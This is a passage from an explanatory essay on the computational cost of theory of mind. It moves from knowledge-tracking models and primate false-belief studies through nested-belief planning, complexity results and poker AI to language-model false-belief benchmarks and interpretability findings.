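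In the last situation, the actor is right by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used such cases in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Phillips and colleagues give the example of John, who thinks he has a house key in his pocket. That key has fallen out, but he has another one in a different pocket that he has forgotten about. The 0.5-bit observer does worse here than the observer with no capacity, because it changes the tag to "does not know" when the item leaves the box and does not change it back when the item returns.

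Rhesus macaques make this mistake. Horschler, Santos and MacLean (2019), in *Do non-human primates really represent others’ ignorance?*, showed monkeys a person watching a plastic lemon go into one of two boxes. While a screen blocked the person's view, the lemon came out and went straight back in. The monkeys then looked about equally long whether the person reached into the right box (3.64 seconds) or the wrong one (3.54 seconds), as if they no longer expected the person to choose either box. In another condition, the box opened and shut out of the person's sight, but the lemon stayed still. These monkeys looked longer at the wrong reach (3.19 seconds against 2.32), so the unseen event alone had not confused them. A second experiment with more monkeys gave the same pattern.

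The monkeys' failure with false beliefs also looks like the 0.5-bit observer's. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues added a third box that the fruit had never entered. Monkeys looked longer when a person who had seen every movement reached into that box, but not when the person had a false belief. In *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008), chimpanzees distinguished knowledge from ignorance but failed with false beliefs, whereas six-year-old children managed both.

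Young children match the model less well. Phillips and colleagues report that children often answer spoken questions about knowledge correctly at three, but usually answer questions about false belief correctly only at four or later. That order fits the model, but children who fail the Sally-Anne task usually point to the marble's real location, while the 0.5-bit observer has almost no preference. Quillien and Taylor-Davies accept that their model probably cannot explain such a strong bias towards the real location. The toddlers in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* also did not show even the expected difference between knowledge and ignorance.

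The model fits the monkey results well, but most of them came before it, so it explains them rather than predicting them. In 2016 Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that monkeys link an agent to a fact and drop the link if the object moves unseen, and Horschler and colleagues designed their experiment to test this idea. The 2016 proposal leads to the same mistakes without assuming limited capacity. The first two strategies also differ by only a tenth of a bit, which a macaque's 6.4 billion neurons can surely store. If limited resources explain the monkeys' failure, the limit is more likely to be on attention, or on how many agents and facts they can track at once. A better test would be the model's prediction that signs of belief attribution should appear more often in species that can process more information.

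### What the bits leave out

The model measures the part of the task that requires the least information. In the simulation, the observer is given A, D and B, which together contain only 2.6 bits. A real observer would have to extract them from what it sees, and even a coarse black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, contains 32,768 bits.

The model also leaves out the information the observer needs to track the world itself. Recording which of three boxes holds the item takes 1.58 bits, so the item's location and the tag together take 2.29. An observer that only needs to predict the actor would do better to store the actor's belief, which takes 1.04 bits, and ignore the item. When Quillien and Taylor-Davies also counted the information used to track the item, knowledge tracking no longer emerged. Observers with little capacity became less certain in general, but were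 no worse at tracking false beliefs than knowledge. Level 3 therefore takes less information than level 4 only for a machine that already tracks the relevant facts for its own purposes, as a household robot would.

Computing the prediction from Z and S also takes work. In a preliminary analysis, Quillien and Taylor-Davies measured this work by how far the record shifts the observer's expectations, and found that belief strategies require more of it. But for an observer with accurate probabilities, this measure equals, on average, the information the observer gains about the actor's choice, so better predictions always score as more work. The measure doesn't count operations, which are trivial in this task because the observer only has to look up a box or assign the boxes equal probabilities.

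The task also leaves out much of ordinary social life. The observer always knows what the actor wants, and the actor forms a false belief only when the item is moved without the actor seeing it. The actor also can't have partial knowledge, such as knowing that box C is empty but not which of the other two boxes holds the item. A person would predict that such an actor will avoid C, but an observer with only a tag could not.

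### Copying someone else's view of the world

Storing one of another person's beliefs takes little memory, but people have beliefs about almost everything. Quillien and Taylor-Davies point out that storing another individual's complete model of the world could take as much memory as storing one's own. Suppose Alice remembers a million facts at 100 bits each, which takes 12.5 megabytes. Storing an equally large model for Bob would double that, and storing one for each of ten people would bring the total to 137.5 megabytes.

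Tags avoid most of the copying, because people who live in the same world share most of their facts. Alice can store "there is an apple on the table" once and mark whether Bob knows it. A million one-bit tags would take 125 kilobytes. If Bob had false beliefs about 1% of the facts, Alice could also list those 10,000 exceptions. With 20 bits to identify each fact and 100 to store Bob's version, the list would take 150 kilobytes. Together, the tags and the list would add about 2% to Alice's memory, whereas a full copy would add 100%. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suspect that people share more than facts in this way. For example, Alice can assume that Bob's concept of an apple is the same as hers without storing a second one.

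Saving memory this way can increase computation. If Bob wrongly thinks that the shop is closed, he may also think that he can't buy milk and that dinner will have to change. Alice can store the first mistake in a few bytes, but she has to work out the mistakes that follow from it whenever they matter, or store them as further exceptions. She also has to decide which of her own facts Bob's mistake affects. This takes almost no work for a marble and two containers, but for a colleague's beliefs about a project, it could take much more computation than storing the original mistake, even before Alice considers what the colleague thinks other people believe.

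## How fast does the cost grow when agents reason about each other's reasoning?

When agents are unsure what others believe, each extra layer of reasoning multiplies the computation required. Suppose a program considers 100 possibilities for what a colleague believes. If it also considers 100 possibilities for what the colleague thinks the program believes, it has 10,000 combinations to consider, and a third layer brings the total to a million. Nested beliefs are therefore the most likely of the five levels to exceed a small machine's capacity. But the computation grows much more slowly when everyone can see the relevant facts, and simulated agents gain little from going beyond second-order beliefs.

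### A game with two planners

The usual mathematical description of one agent acting under uncertainty is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It lists the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their likely effects, what the agent may observe, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a probability for every state and updates those probabilities after each observation.

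In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. A player who starts with no idea is 85% sure after one growl and 97% sure after two from the same side, so they need two matching growls before opening a door is worthwhile.

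In the two-player version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each player therefore has to judge whether the other has just opened a door. A creaking sound gives some evidence, but it also helps to know what the other player has heard, because a player who has heard only one growl will probably keep listening.

An ordinary POMDP can include the other player only as noise, for instance as a 10% chance of opening each door. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the interactive POMDP, in which each state combines the physical situation with a model of the other player. The model can include the other player's beliefs, rewards and senses. After each move, the first player works out what the other would have done, heard and concluded under each possible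 model.

The other player's beliefs can include a model of the first player, which can include a model of the other player, and so on without end. No program can compute such an endless series exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a nesting level, *l*:

- At *l* = 0, a player has beliefs only about the tiger and treats the other player as noise.
- At *l* = 1, it also has beliefs about what the other player believes about the tiger.
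- At *l* = 2, it has beliefs about what the other player believes about its own beliefs.

The nesting level therefore equals the order of belief, and level 5 on the five-level scale starts at *l* = 2. A player with any fixed *l* may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply. Raising *l* does not remove this weakness, because a perfect player would have to model an opponent that was modelling it just as perfectly.

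### What does each extra layer cost?

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, made small problems of this kind manageable by sampling. The program keeps N samples, each of which is one guess about where the tiger is and what the other player believes. It updates them after every move:

1. For each sample, it solves the other player's planning problem to predict that player's action.
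2. It works out where the tiger would now be.
3. It works out what the other player might have heard, and how that would change the other player's beliefs.
4. It gives more weight to the samples that fit what it heard itself, and draws N new samples in proportion to the weights.

At *l* = 2, the other player's beliefs are themselves a set of samples, so the third step runs the whole procedure again inside each sample. With K other agents, the program has to solve up to about (KN)ˡ models. The table shows this number for N = 100, with rough estimates of the time needed on the Raspberry Pi from Cogliati's ladder, at 13.5 billion FLOP/s. The estimates assume 10,000 operations per model, about what it takes to plan four moves ahead in the one-player tiger game.

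| Nesting level | Models, one other agent | Time | Models, four other agents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | under 0.1 milliseconds | 400 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7 milliseconds | 160,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.7 seconds | 64,000,000 | 47 seconds |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 74 seconds | 25,600,000,000 | 5 hours |

A Commodore 64 would need 40 seconds for the first entry and more than an hour for the second. These figures apply to programs that build every nested model explicitly, not to language models, whose scores on nested-belief questions depend on what they have learned from text.

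The running times Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz measured roughly follow the formula but grow somewhat faster. On a Pentium IV, a desktop chip of the early 2000s, one update with 500 samples took 0.148 seconds at *l* = 1 and 2 minutes 23 seconds at *l* = 2. That is nearly 1,000 times as long, whereas the formula suggests 500 times. The program also needed considerably more samples at *l* = 2 to reach the same accuracy, so the second layer takes more computation than the table implies.

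Looking further ahead can take just as much computing. In the two-player tiger game, a player has three actions and can hear six combinations of growls and creaks, so each move multiplies the possible futures by 18. Even at *l* = 1, planning two moves ahead took 1.4 seconds, three moves took 1 minute 44 seconds, and four took 19 minutes. At five, the program ran out of memory. When it used only a random sample of the possible sounds, it could plan seven moves ahead in 12 minutes.

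Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also suggest using fewer samples in the deeper layers, because deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the decision. They calculate that if each layer had half as many samples as the one above, 100 in the top layer would mean no more than 200 in total. But this adds the layers together, which would be right only if all the samples in one layer shared a single set in the next. In the procedure they describe, every sample has its own set, so three layers would contain 100 × 50 × 25 = 125,000 samples. Using 100 in every layer would take a million, so the saving is still useful but much smaller than their calculation suggests.

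A larger reduction in computing is possible when both players can see the whole state of the world, as in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013). The program doesn't have to guess what the other player believes, so each layer needs only one list of what a player at that depth would do in each state. The program uses each list to compute the next. The number of steps is proportional to the number of layers, the number of moves ahead and the square of the number of states. With 100 states and ten moves, each layer takes about 100,000 steps, and a Commodore 64 could finish three layers in 12 seconds.

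Hoang and Low then use these lists in a world that their own agent can see only partly. The agent is uncertain about the state but assumes that the other player sees everything. This assumption is a good approximation when both have accurate sensors, and it made much larger problems solvable. However, the agent would fail the Sally-Anne task because it would predict that Sally goes straight to the box. Most of the computation in nested reasoning thus goes to handling uncertainty about what others believe, and an agent that leaves this uncertainty out cannot represent false beliefs.

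### Is the problem hard in general?

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, with no limit on time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A typical example is working out whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length, which means finding a move that leaves the player a good answer to every reply, and so on. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in this class. In the worst case, every known method for solving such problems takes time that grows exponentially, so adding a single item to the problem can double the work.

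Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that an interactive POMDP is PSPACE-hard if the agent plans a limited number of moves ahead. If it plans for an unlimited future, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case. Both results also hold for an ordinary POMDP, in which an agent plans alone under uncertainty, so they don't prove that reasoning about other minds needs enormous computers.

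*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) leaves out planning and studies only beliefs. The problem is to decide whether a statement such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is true after a series of actions. The paper uses dynamic epistemic logic, which represents a situation as a set of possible worlds. Links between the worlds show which ones each agent considers possible, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. An action consists of one or more events that some agents may be unable to tell apart. When Anne moves the marble, for example, one event is the move and another is nothing happening, which is the only event Sally considers possible. The situation is updated by pairing every world with every event that could happen in it.

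This problem is also PSPACE-hard. The proof takes a logic puzzle known to be PSPACE-hard, which alternates phrases like "for every" and "there is", and translates it into statements about beliefs. It replaces "for every" with "the agent believes" and "there is" with "the agent considers it possible".

Van de Pol and colleagues found that the problem is NP-hard in this model even for first-order beliefs, so the difficulty doesn't come from the depth of nesting, contrary to what cognitive scientists often assume. Nobody knows how to solve NP-hard problems, such as drawing up school timetables, quickly in every case. The researchers also tried limiting seven quantities in various combinations, including the number of agents, the number of basic facts and the length of the statement. They found the problem tractable only when there are both few actions and few possible events in each, though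 they left two combinations undecided.

This limit matters because every action can multiply the number of worlds. With two events per action, ten actions can turn one world into 1,024, and with four events, into about a million. Once the program has built the final set of worlds, each extra level of nested belief adds little computation. With 64 worlds, evaluating each "believes" in a statement requires checking at most 4,096 pairs of worlds, so a Commodore 64 could check a third-order belief in about half a second.

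### Does this make ordinary social life expensive?

A hardness result describes how quickly the computation needed in the worst case grows as problems get bigger, so it is a poor guide to small or typical cases. The logician Thomas Bolander has written the false-belief task in dynamic epistemic logic with no more than four events in any action. A program can solve a case of that size almost instantly, whatever complexity class the general problem belongs to.

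Real life involves more than a few actions, but most of them are unrelated. Suppose 50 things may or may not have happened at the office while a colleague was on holiday. Considering every combination would take 2⁵⁰ worlds, or about a quadrillion. If the events are unrelated, a program can store them as 50 separate yes-or-no entries. The combinations matter only when one event depends on others, such as a message she would have received only if two other people had both spoken to a third. The worst cases in the proofs consist entirely of such dependencies.

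A social agent can also settle for a good guess, as people do when they misjudge one another. Many tasks that machines do every day are hard in this same sense. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that learning to model another agent as a simple machine with a fixed set of internal states is NP-complete, even though such a model includes no beliefs. Researchers still build useful programs that predict other agents, often by counting how many times an agent has taken each action in each situation.

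Everyday belief reasoning may still be hard in some cases. Van de Pol and colleagues argue that since people can do it, they must be solving some restricted version of the problem. It is an open question whether everyday situations have few enough actions and events for the problem to be easy, and this is hard to test because it is unclear what should count as one action. Nesting may also be difficult for people for another reason, such as limited working memory, even if it isn't what makes the logical problem hard.

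### How many layers are worth having?

People seem to use very few steps of reasoning about each other. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, describe players by how many steps of thinking they do. A player who does zero steps chooses at random, and a player who does *k* steps chooses the best response to a mixture of players who do fewer. An average of 1.5 steps fits the data from many experimental games.

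In one well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Random picks average 50, so a one-step player, who assumes the others pick randomly, picks 33. If players take 1.5 steps on average and the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, as is usually assumed, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to pick randomly and 60% to pick 33. Those picks average 40, so the two-step player picks 27. A player who continued this reasoning forever would pick 0 and would usually lose, because the other players don't go that far.

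Steps and orders of belief are counted differently. A one-step player assumes everyone else plays at random, and so attributes no beliefs to them. A two-step player assumes that some of the others expect random play, which is a first-order belief. An average of 1.5 steps therefore puts the typical player below level 5. But that average comes from unfamiliar games with modest stakes, and people can reason more deeply when a story requires it.

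Simulations suggest that agents lose little by limiting how many levels deep they reason about each other's reasoning. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had programs with different orders of theory of mind compete in four games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. In the fourth, each player had five tokens worth 1 to 5 and played one per round, and the higher token won.

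Rock-paper-scissors shows how the orders differ. If Ann has often played paper, a zero-order opponent notices the habit and plays scissors. A first-order Ann expects this and plays rock. A second-order opponent expects Ann to do so and plays paper. In all four games, first- and second-order players clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, but a third order added much less. De Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in the two versions with five moves. They included these because, with only three moves, deeper reasoning soon leads back to a move that shallower reasoning would also have chosen, which could have explained the small gain from a third order.

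These games are all purely competitive, but trading gives a similar result. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, found that first-order agents made better trades, and that second-order agents did better still by considering the offers others might make. Orders above the second again brought diminishing returns.

Under the sampling formula, a program with 100 samples would need 100 times as much computation for the third order as for the second if there is one other agent, and 400 times as much if there are four. The small gain rarely justifies that much extra computation for a machine that deals mainly with people. It could for a machine that deals with other programs, because the useful depth depends on how deeply the others reason.

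### Pluribus: strong play without models of minds

A program can sometimes compete with people who reason about one another even if it doesn't do so itself. Pluribus, the poker program in Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where bluffing and reading opponents are central skills. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, so the result is unlikely to be luck. In a second experiment, five copies of Pluribus played one professional at a time and won by 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

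The hardware was modest even for 2019. Training took eight days on one 64-core server with less than 512 GB of memory, or 12,400 core hours. Renting this computing power would have cost about $144. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers worked, training their earlier two-player program, Libratus, took about 15 million core hours, about 1,200 times as many.

During play, Pluribus ran on two processors with 28 cores in total and less than 128 GB of memory, and took about 20 seconds per hand. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, this was more than an ordinary personal computer had at the time. The two processors can do at most about 1 trillion FLOP/s, and a high-end desktop PC of 2026 can match their speed and memory.

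Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, the program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse every other option would have done. It added the differences to a running total for each option, called its regret, and afterwards chose options with high regret more often. To keep the problem small, it grouped similar hands together and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. In real games, it improved on this basic strategy by searching a few moves ahead. To allow for opponents changing their style, the search let each player continue with the basic strategy or with one of three variants, which folded more, called more or raised more.

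Pluribus did not need a model of what a particular opponent believed. It had no information about who its opponents were, and it did not adapt to their habits. It played a fixed strategy that was strong because it was hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random with equal probability cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent is thinking. Every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy with the same guarantee, and a computer can look for it without working through "she thinks that he thinks" one layer at a time. There is no such guarantee in the six-player games Pluribus played, but the method still worked.

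One part of Pluribus came close to considering what its opponents were thinking. If it bet only when it had strong cards, its opponents would learn to fold. So before each decision, it worked out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, and balanced its bets so that they revealed little about its cards. This protected it from anything an opponent might infer, but it did not estimate what any opponent had actually inferred.

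The approach depends on fixed rules, known goals and unlimited practice, which most social situations don't offer. Even in poker, where these conditions hold, a fixed strategy can't take full advantage of a weak player. Cooperation is a bigger problem, because a strategy that is hard to exploit doesn't help a program agree on a plan with a person. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances before they move. Cicero learned from records of human games as well as from self-play. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planner that used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do.

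## How large must a language model be to reason about what others think?

A language model with 80 million parameters can learn to answer questions about false beliefs in one narrow kind of story, and it would run on a Raspberry Pi. Handling unfamiliar stories has so far taken much larger models. The best of 41 models in a 2026 comparison had 13 billion parameters, few enough to fit on one high-end graphics card, and it still made more mistakes than people did. Models of any size can also answer correctly by using patterns in the wording, so the model size a test seems to require depends on how well the test rules this out.

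### What it costs to run a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes an answer by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting the next. Like simpler networks, it uses about 2 FLOP per parameter, in this case for each token it reads or writes. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up a gigabyte of memory.

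The table applies this to a 100-token false-belief story (about 80 words). The times assume the Raspberry Pi from Cogliati's ladder runs at its full 13.5 billion FLOP/s, which real programs rarely reach.

| Parameters | Memory at 8 bits each | FLOP per token | FLOP to read the story | Time on a Raspberry Pi 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 80 MB | 160 million | 16 billion | 1.2 seconds |
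| 1.1 billion | 1.1 GB | 2.2 billion | 220 billion | 16 seconds |
| 7 billion | 7 GB | 14 billion | 1.4 trillion | Does not fit |
| 13 billion | 13 GB | 26 billion | 2.6 trillion | Does not fit |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 140 billion | 14 trillion | Does not fit |

The machines below the Raspberry Pi are too small to run even the model in the first row. A Cray-1 could do the arithmetic in 100 seconds, but its memory would hold only a tenth of the parameters. A Commodore 64 would need a week for the arithmetic and more than a thousand times its memory. Watson, the next machine above the Raspberry Pi, could read the story with the 13-billion-parameter model in about 0.03 seconds. Ordinary household computers fall between these two. An RTX 4090 graphics card, with 24 GB of memory, can hold the 13-billion-parameter model but not the largest one.

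A language model writes more slowly than it reads because the processor can read many tokens of a story each time it fetches the parameters, but has to fetch them all again for every token it writes. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 1,000 GB per second, so it could write at most 77 tokens a second with the 13-billion-parameter model.

Even the smallest model here needs 80,000 times as much memory as the 1,000-byte table of where each agent last saw each object, because the model also has to extract that information from sentences.

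### What can a tiny network learn?

The best evidence for small models comes from networks trained only on Sally-Anne stories. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, wrote a program that generates these stories, each with four to six characters, one object and three or four containers. The characters enter a room, and each moves the object to one of the containers just before leaving for good. The program picks from only 12 names, 10 containers and four objects.

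The main version of the network had 370 million parameters. Wang and Wang trained a separate copy on at least a million stories for each of 12 combinations of characters, containers and encounters. All the training questions were first-order, such as where Oliver thinks the apple is. The researchers then tested the network on second-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the apple is, and on third-order questions.

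The network answered nearly all the first-order questions correctly. With three containers, guessing would be right 33% of the time, but the network got 56% to 79% of the second-order questions right, depending on the story's complexity, and 46% to 69% of the third-order ones. It did about as well with four containers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Wang and Wang also varied the network's size from 80 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Accuracy on the harder questions rose above 80% at around a billion parameters and, to their surprise, was not much lower at 80 million. They concluded that tiny language models have substantial potential for higher-order theory of mind.

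### A shortcut that beats the network

Random guessing is too low a standard for these second-order questions. Under Wang and Wang's marking rules, Oliver knows what Jack thinks if Oliver was in the room when Jack left. Otherwise, Oliver assumes that Jack agrees with him. The right answer is therefore always either Jack's belief or Oliver's, and the network had already learned to find both.

Suppose a program ignores Jack and always answers with Oliver's own belief. It is right whenever Oliver did not see Jack leave, and sometimes right by luck when he did. Four characters make 12 ordered pairs, and in four of these the first character saw the second leave. The program would therefore be right on two-thirds of the questions, plus a third of the rest by luck, or 78% in total. The table shows the same calculation, which Wang and Wang do not report, for all six settings with three containers.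 It assumes that the characters in each question are chosen at random.

| Characters | Cases of one seeing another leave | Network's second-order accuracy | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7% | 77.8% |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 8 | 62.3% | 73.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9% | 82.2% |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8% | 80.0% |

The shortcut scores higher than the network in five of the six settings, and in five of the six with four containers. The network didn't always use the shortcut, or it would have scored higher, and it may not have used it at all. But a network could also score far above 33% by sometimes giving one character's belief and sometimes the other's, without working out who had seen whom. The evidence for level 5, nested beliefs, is therefore weak at 80 million parameters. The networks with about a billion parameters did better than the shortcut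 in most settings, so they may have learned something more.

The first-order questions are also easier than they look. Every character moves the object just before leaving, so the network can work out where Oliver thinks the object is from the one sentence that says where he moved it. That still counts as level 4, because Butterfill and Apperly's principles require only a record of where each agent last encountered an object. But a few lines of ordinary code could do the same for stories this uniform, so 80 million parameters is probably far more than the minimum.

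### Forty-one models and 192 unfamiliar stories

General-purpose models learn from huge collections of ordinary text and must handle stories that nobody designed for them. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 such models from five families. All were open models, whose parameters anyone can download. This let the researchers compare results with each model's size and amount of training, which companies often keep secret for their best products.

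In one of the stories, David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out buying snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. The text ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or a sentence about where David goes to get it. The model passes if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" as the next word. In a matching version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer is "fridge".

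Trott and colleagues used 12 such scenarios with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in which place they mentioned first and which they mentioned last, so a model could not do well just by picking the place mentioned most recently. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had given the passages to 613 people, who each read one.

Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction when David saw the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%.

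Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise in accuracy of about 8 percentage points. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a clear difference once the researchers allowed for size. If the trend continued, a model would need about 140 billion parameters to match people, but the trend seems to flatten well before that. The version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters did not beat the one with 13 billion. In an additional test of seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, the best scored 73.4%.

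The test's format doesn't explain the gap. Trott and colleagues also rephrased the endings as questions for the models trained to follow instructions. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

### Can extra training give a small model the general skill?

Developers have made models much better at mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for right answers and adjusts its parameters to make them more likely. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used this method to try to teach theory of mind to one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. It received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for using the required format.

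The researchers trained it on every combination of three tests, with 900 examples from each:

- HiToM has stories from a template, in which characters enter, leave and move objects. Each question has 15 possible answers, and the hardest ones are fourth-order.
- FANToM has natural conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what the others said.
- ExploreToM has stories that a program chose because models found them difficult.

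Two further tests were reserved to check whether the skill carried over. OpenToM has longer stories about hidden and moved objects. The FANToM list questions use the same kind of conversations as FANToM, but the model must list everyone who knows a certain fact.

| Test | Accuracy before training | After training on this test alone | After training only on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% | 14.5% to 24.0% |
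| HiToM | 44.4% | 82.9% | 37.1% to 42.5% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% | 54.4% to 59.5% |
| OpenToM | 59.2% | Not used for training | 56.9% to 61.8% |

Training greatly improved the model's score on the test it was trained on but barely improved its scores on other tests. On the list questions, the seven trained versions scored between 40.9% and 45.9%, compared with 43.0% before training. A model that had learned to work out who knew what in a conversation should have been able to use that skill on the list questions.

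On HiToM, the model answered 65.8% of first-order questions and 34.2% of fourth-order questions correctly before training. After training on first-, second- and third-order questions, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it only on fourth-order questions, its first-order score fell to 35.0%. Someone who could follow four layers of belief would also be able to follow one, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had learned regularities in the template that made the longest questions easiest.

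Wang and Wang saw a similar pattern, in which training on simple questions helped with more deeply nested ones, and took it as a sign of theory of mind. Both studies used stories built from templates in which characters enter, leave and move one object. A shortcut could explain much of Wang and Wang's result, so it is safer to doubt that either result shows theory of mind.

### Why a narrow skill fits and a general one does not

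An 80-million-parameter network can do almost perfectly on one kind of story while a model nearly a hundred times larger struggles with others, because the stories require different amounts of knowledge. Wang and Wang's network had to learn only 26 nouns and a few sentence patterns. A model reading the story about the wine has to know that a person buying snacks can't see into the garage, that wine goes in a fridge to cool, and that people usually look for things where they left them. There are a great many such facts, and a model has to store them in its parameters. In unfamiliar settings, a model probably uses most of its parameters to understand the situation rather than to work out what someone believes.

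The evidence that size helps is reasonably good up to about 13 billion parameters, but size alone is not enough. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Rivière, Jones and Trott tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models on the same 192 passages at many points during training. Pythia is an older family of similar sizes, trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its extra training. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training.

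It is less certain that a small model can never learn the general skill. Sarangi and Salam trained only one model, with a few thousand examples at most, and did not give a larger model the same training. A larger model might have learned the same tricks. Their result shows that one method failed at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't establish a minimum size.

### Do models follow beliefs or word patterns?

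Sceptics have long argued that language models pass these tests by matching words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to such tasks. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that she could see the popcorn.

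The word "thinks" causes a similar error. Trott and colleagues found that when a passage ended with "David thinks", models were more likely to choose the old location, even if David had watched the wine being moved. People often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be false, so the word suggests a false belief. Human readers had the same bias, about as strongly as the average of the 41 models. The bias is therefore weak evidence that models lack something people have, but it inflates scores on false-belief stories and lowers them on true-belief ones.

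Rivière and colleagues found a more damaging mistake in the best model. They changed the last sentence of each story to be about Marta, who moved the wine to the fridge herself and so must know it is there. At the end of its main training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still gave "garage" the higher probability when the sentence used "Marta thinks". It was more likely to choose the old location if David had a false belief, as if it had mixed up the two characters. The model could report where the wine was at the start and end and who had moved it to the fridge, but it tended to name Marta when asked who had put it in the garage.

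At that stage, the model also scored below chance on false-belief passages that did not use the word "thinks". Further training to follow instructions markedly improved its scores on those passages but did not change the bias from "thinks". Such biases can be stronger in larger models. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn report in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) that small OLMo 2 models do worse on false-belief stories than on true-belief ones, while larger ones do better on false-belief stories. A model that had become better at tracking beliefs should do well on both.

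Evidence from a model's internal workings counts against the simplest version of the objection, that models only recall stories they have read. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model has 1,920 attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier parts of a text. The researchers ran it on pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether Alice was looking when someone moved an object. They then copied a single head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

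Two groups of attention heads mattered most. One, in the middle to later layers, responded when Alice's belief no longer matched the world. The other, closer to the output, retrieved the old or the new location as the answer. Altering the mismatch signal made the second group switch its attention from one location to the other.

The model used the same heads in two tasks that did not involve beliefs. One was about a photograph that had gone out of date, like the Polaroid in Zaitchik's control for the Sally-Anne test. The other was about computer code that either copies a list or gives it a second name. A copy keeps the old contents when the original list changes, while a second name refers to the changed list. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs closely matched those for code, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). Sahin and colleagues could also make the model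 answer a belief question wrongly by adding a signal taken from the photograph task.

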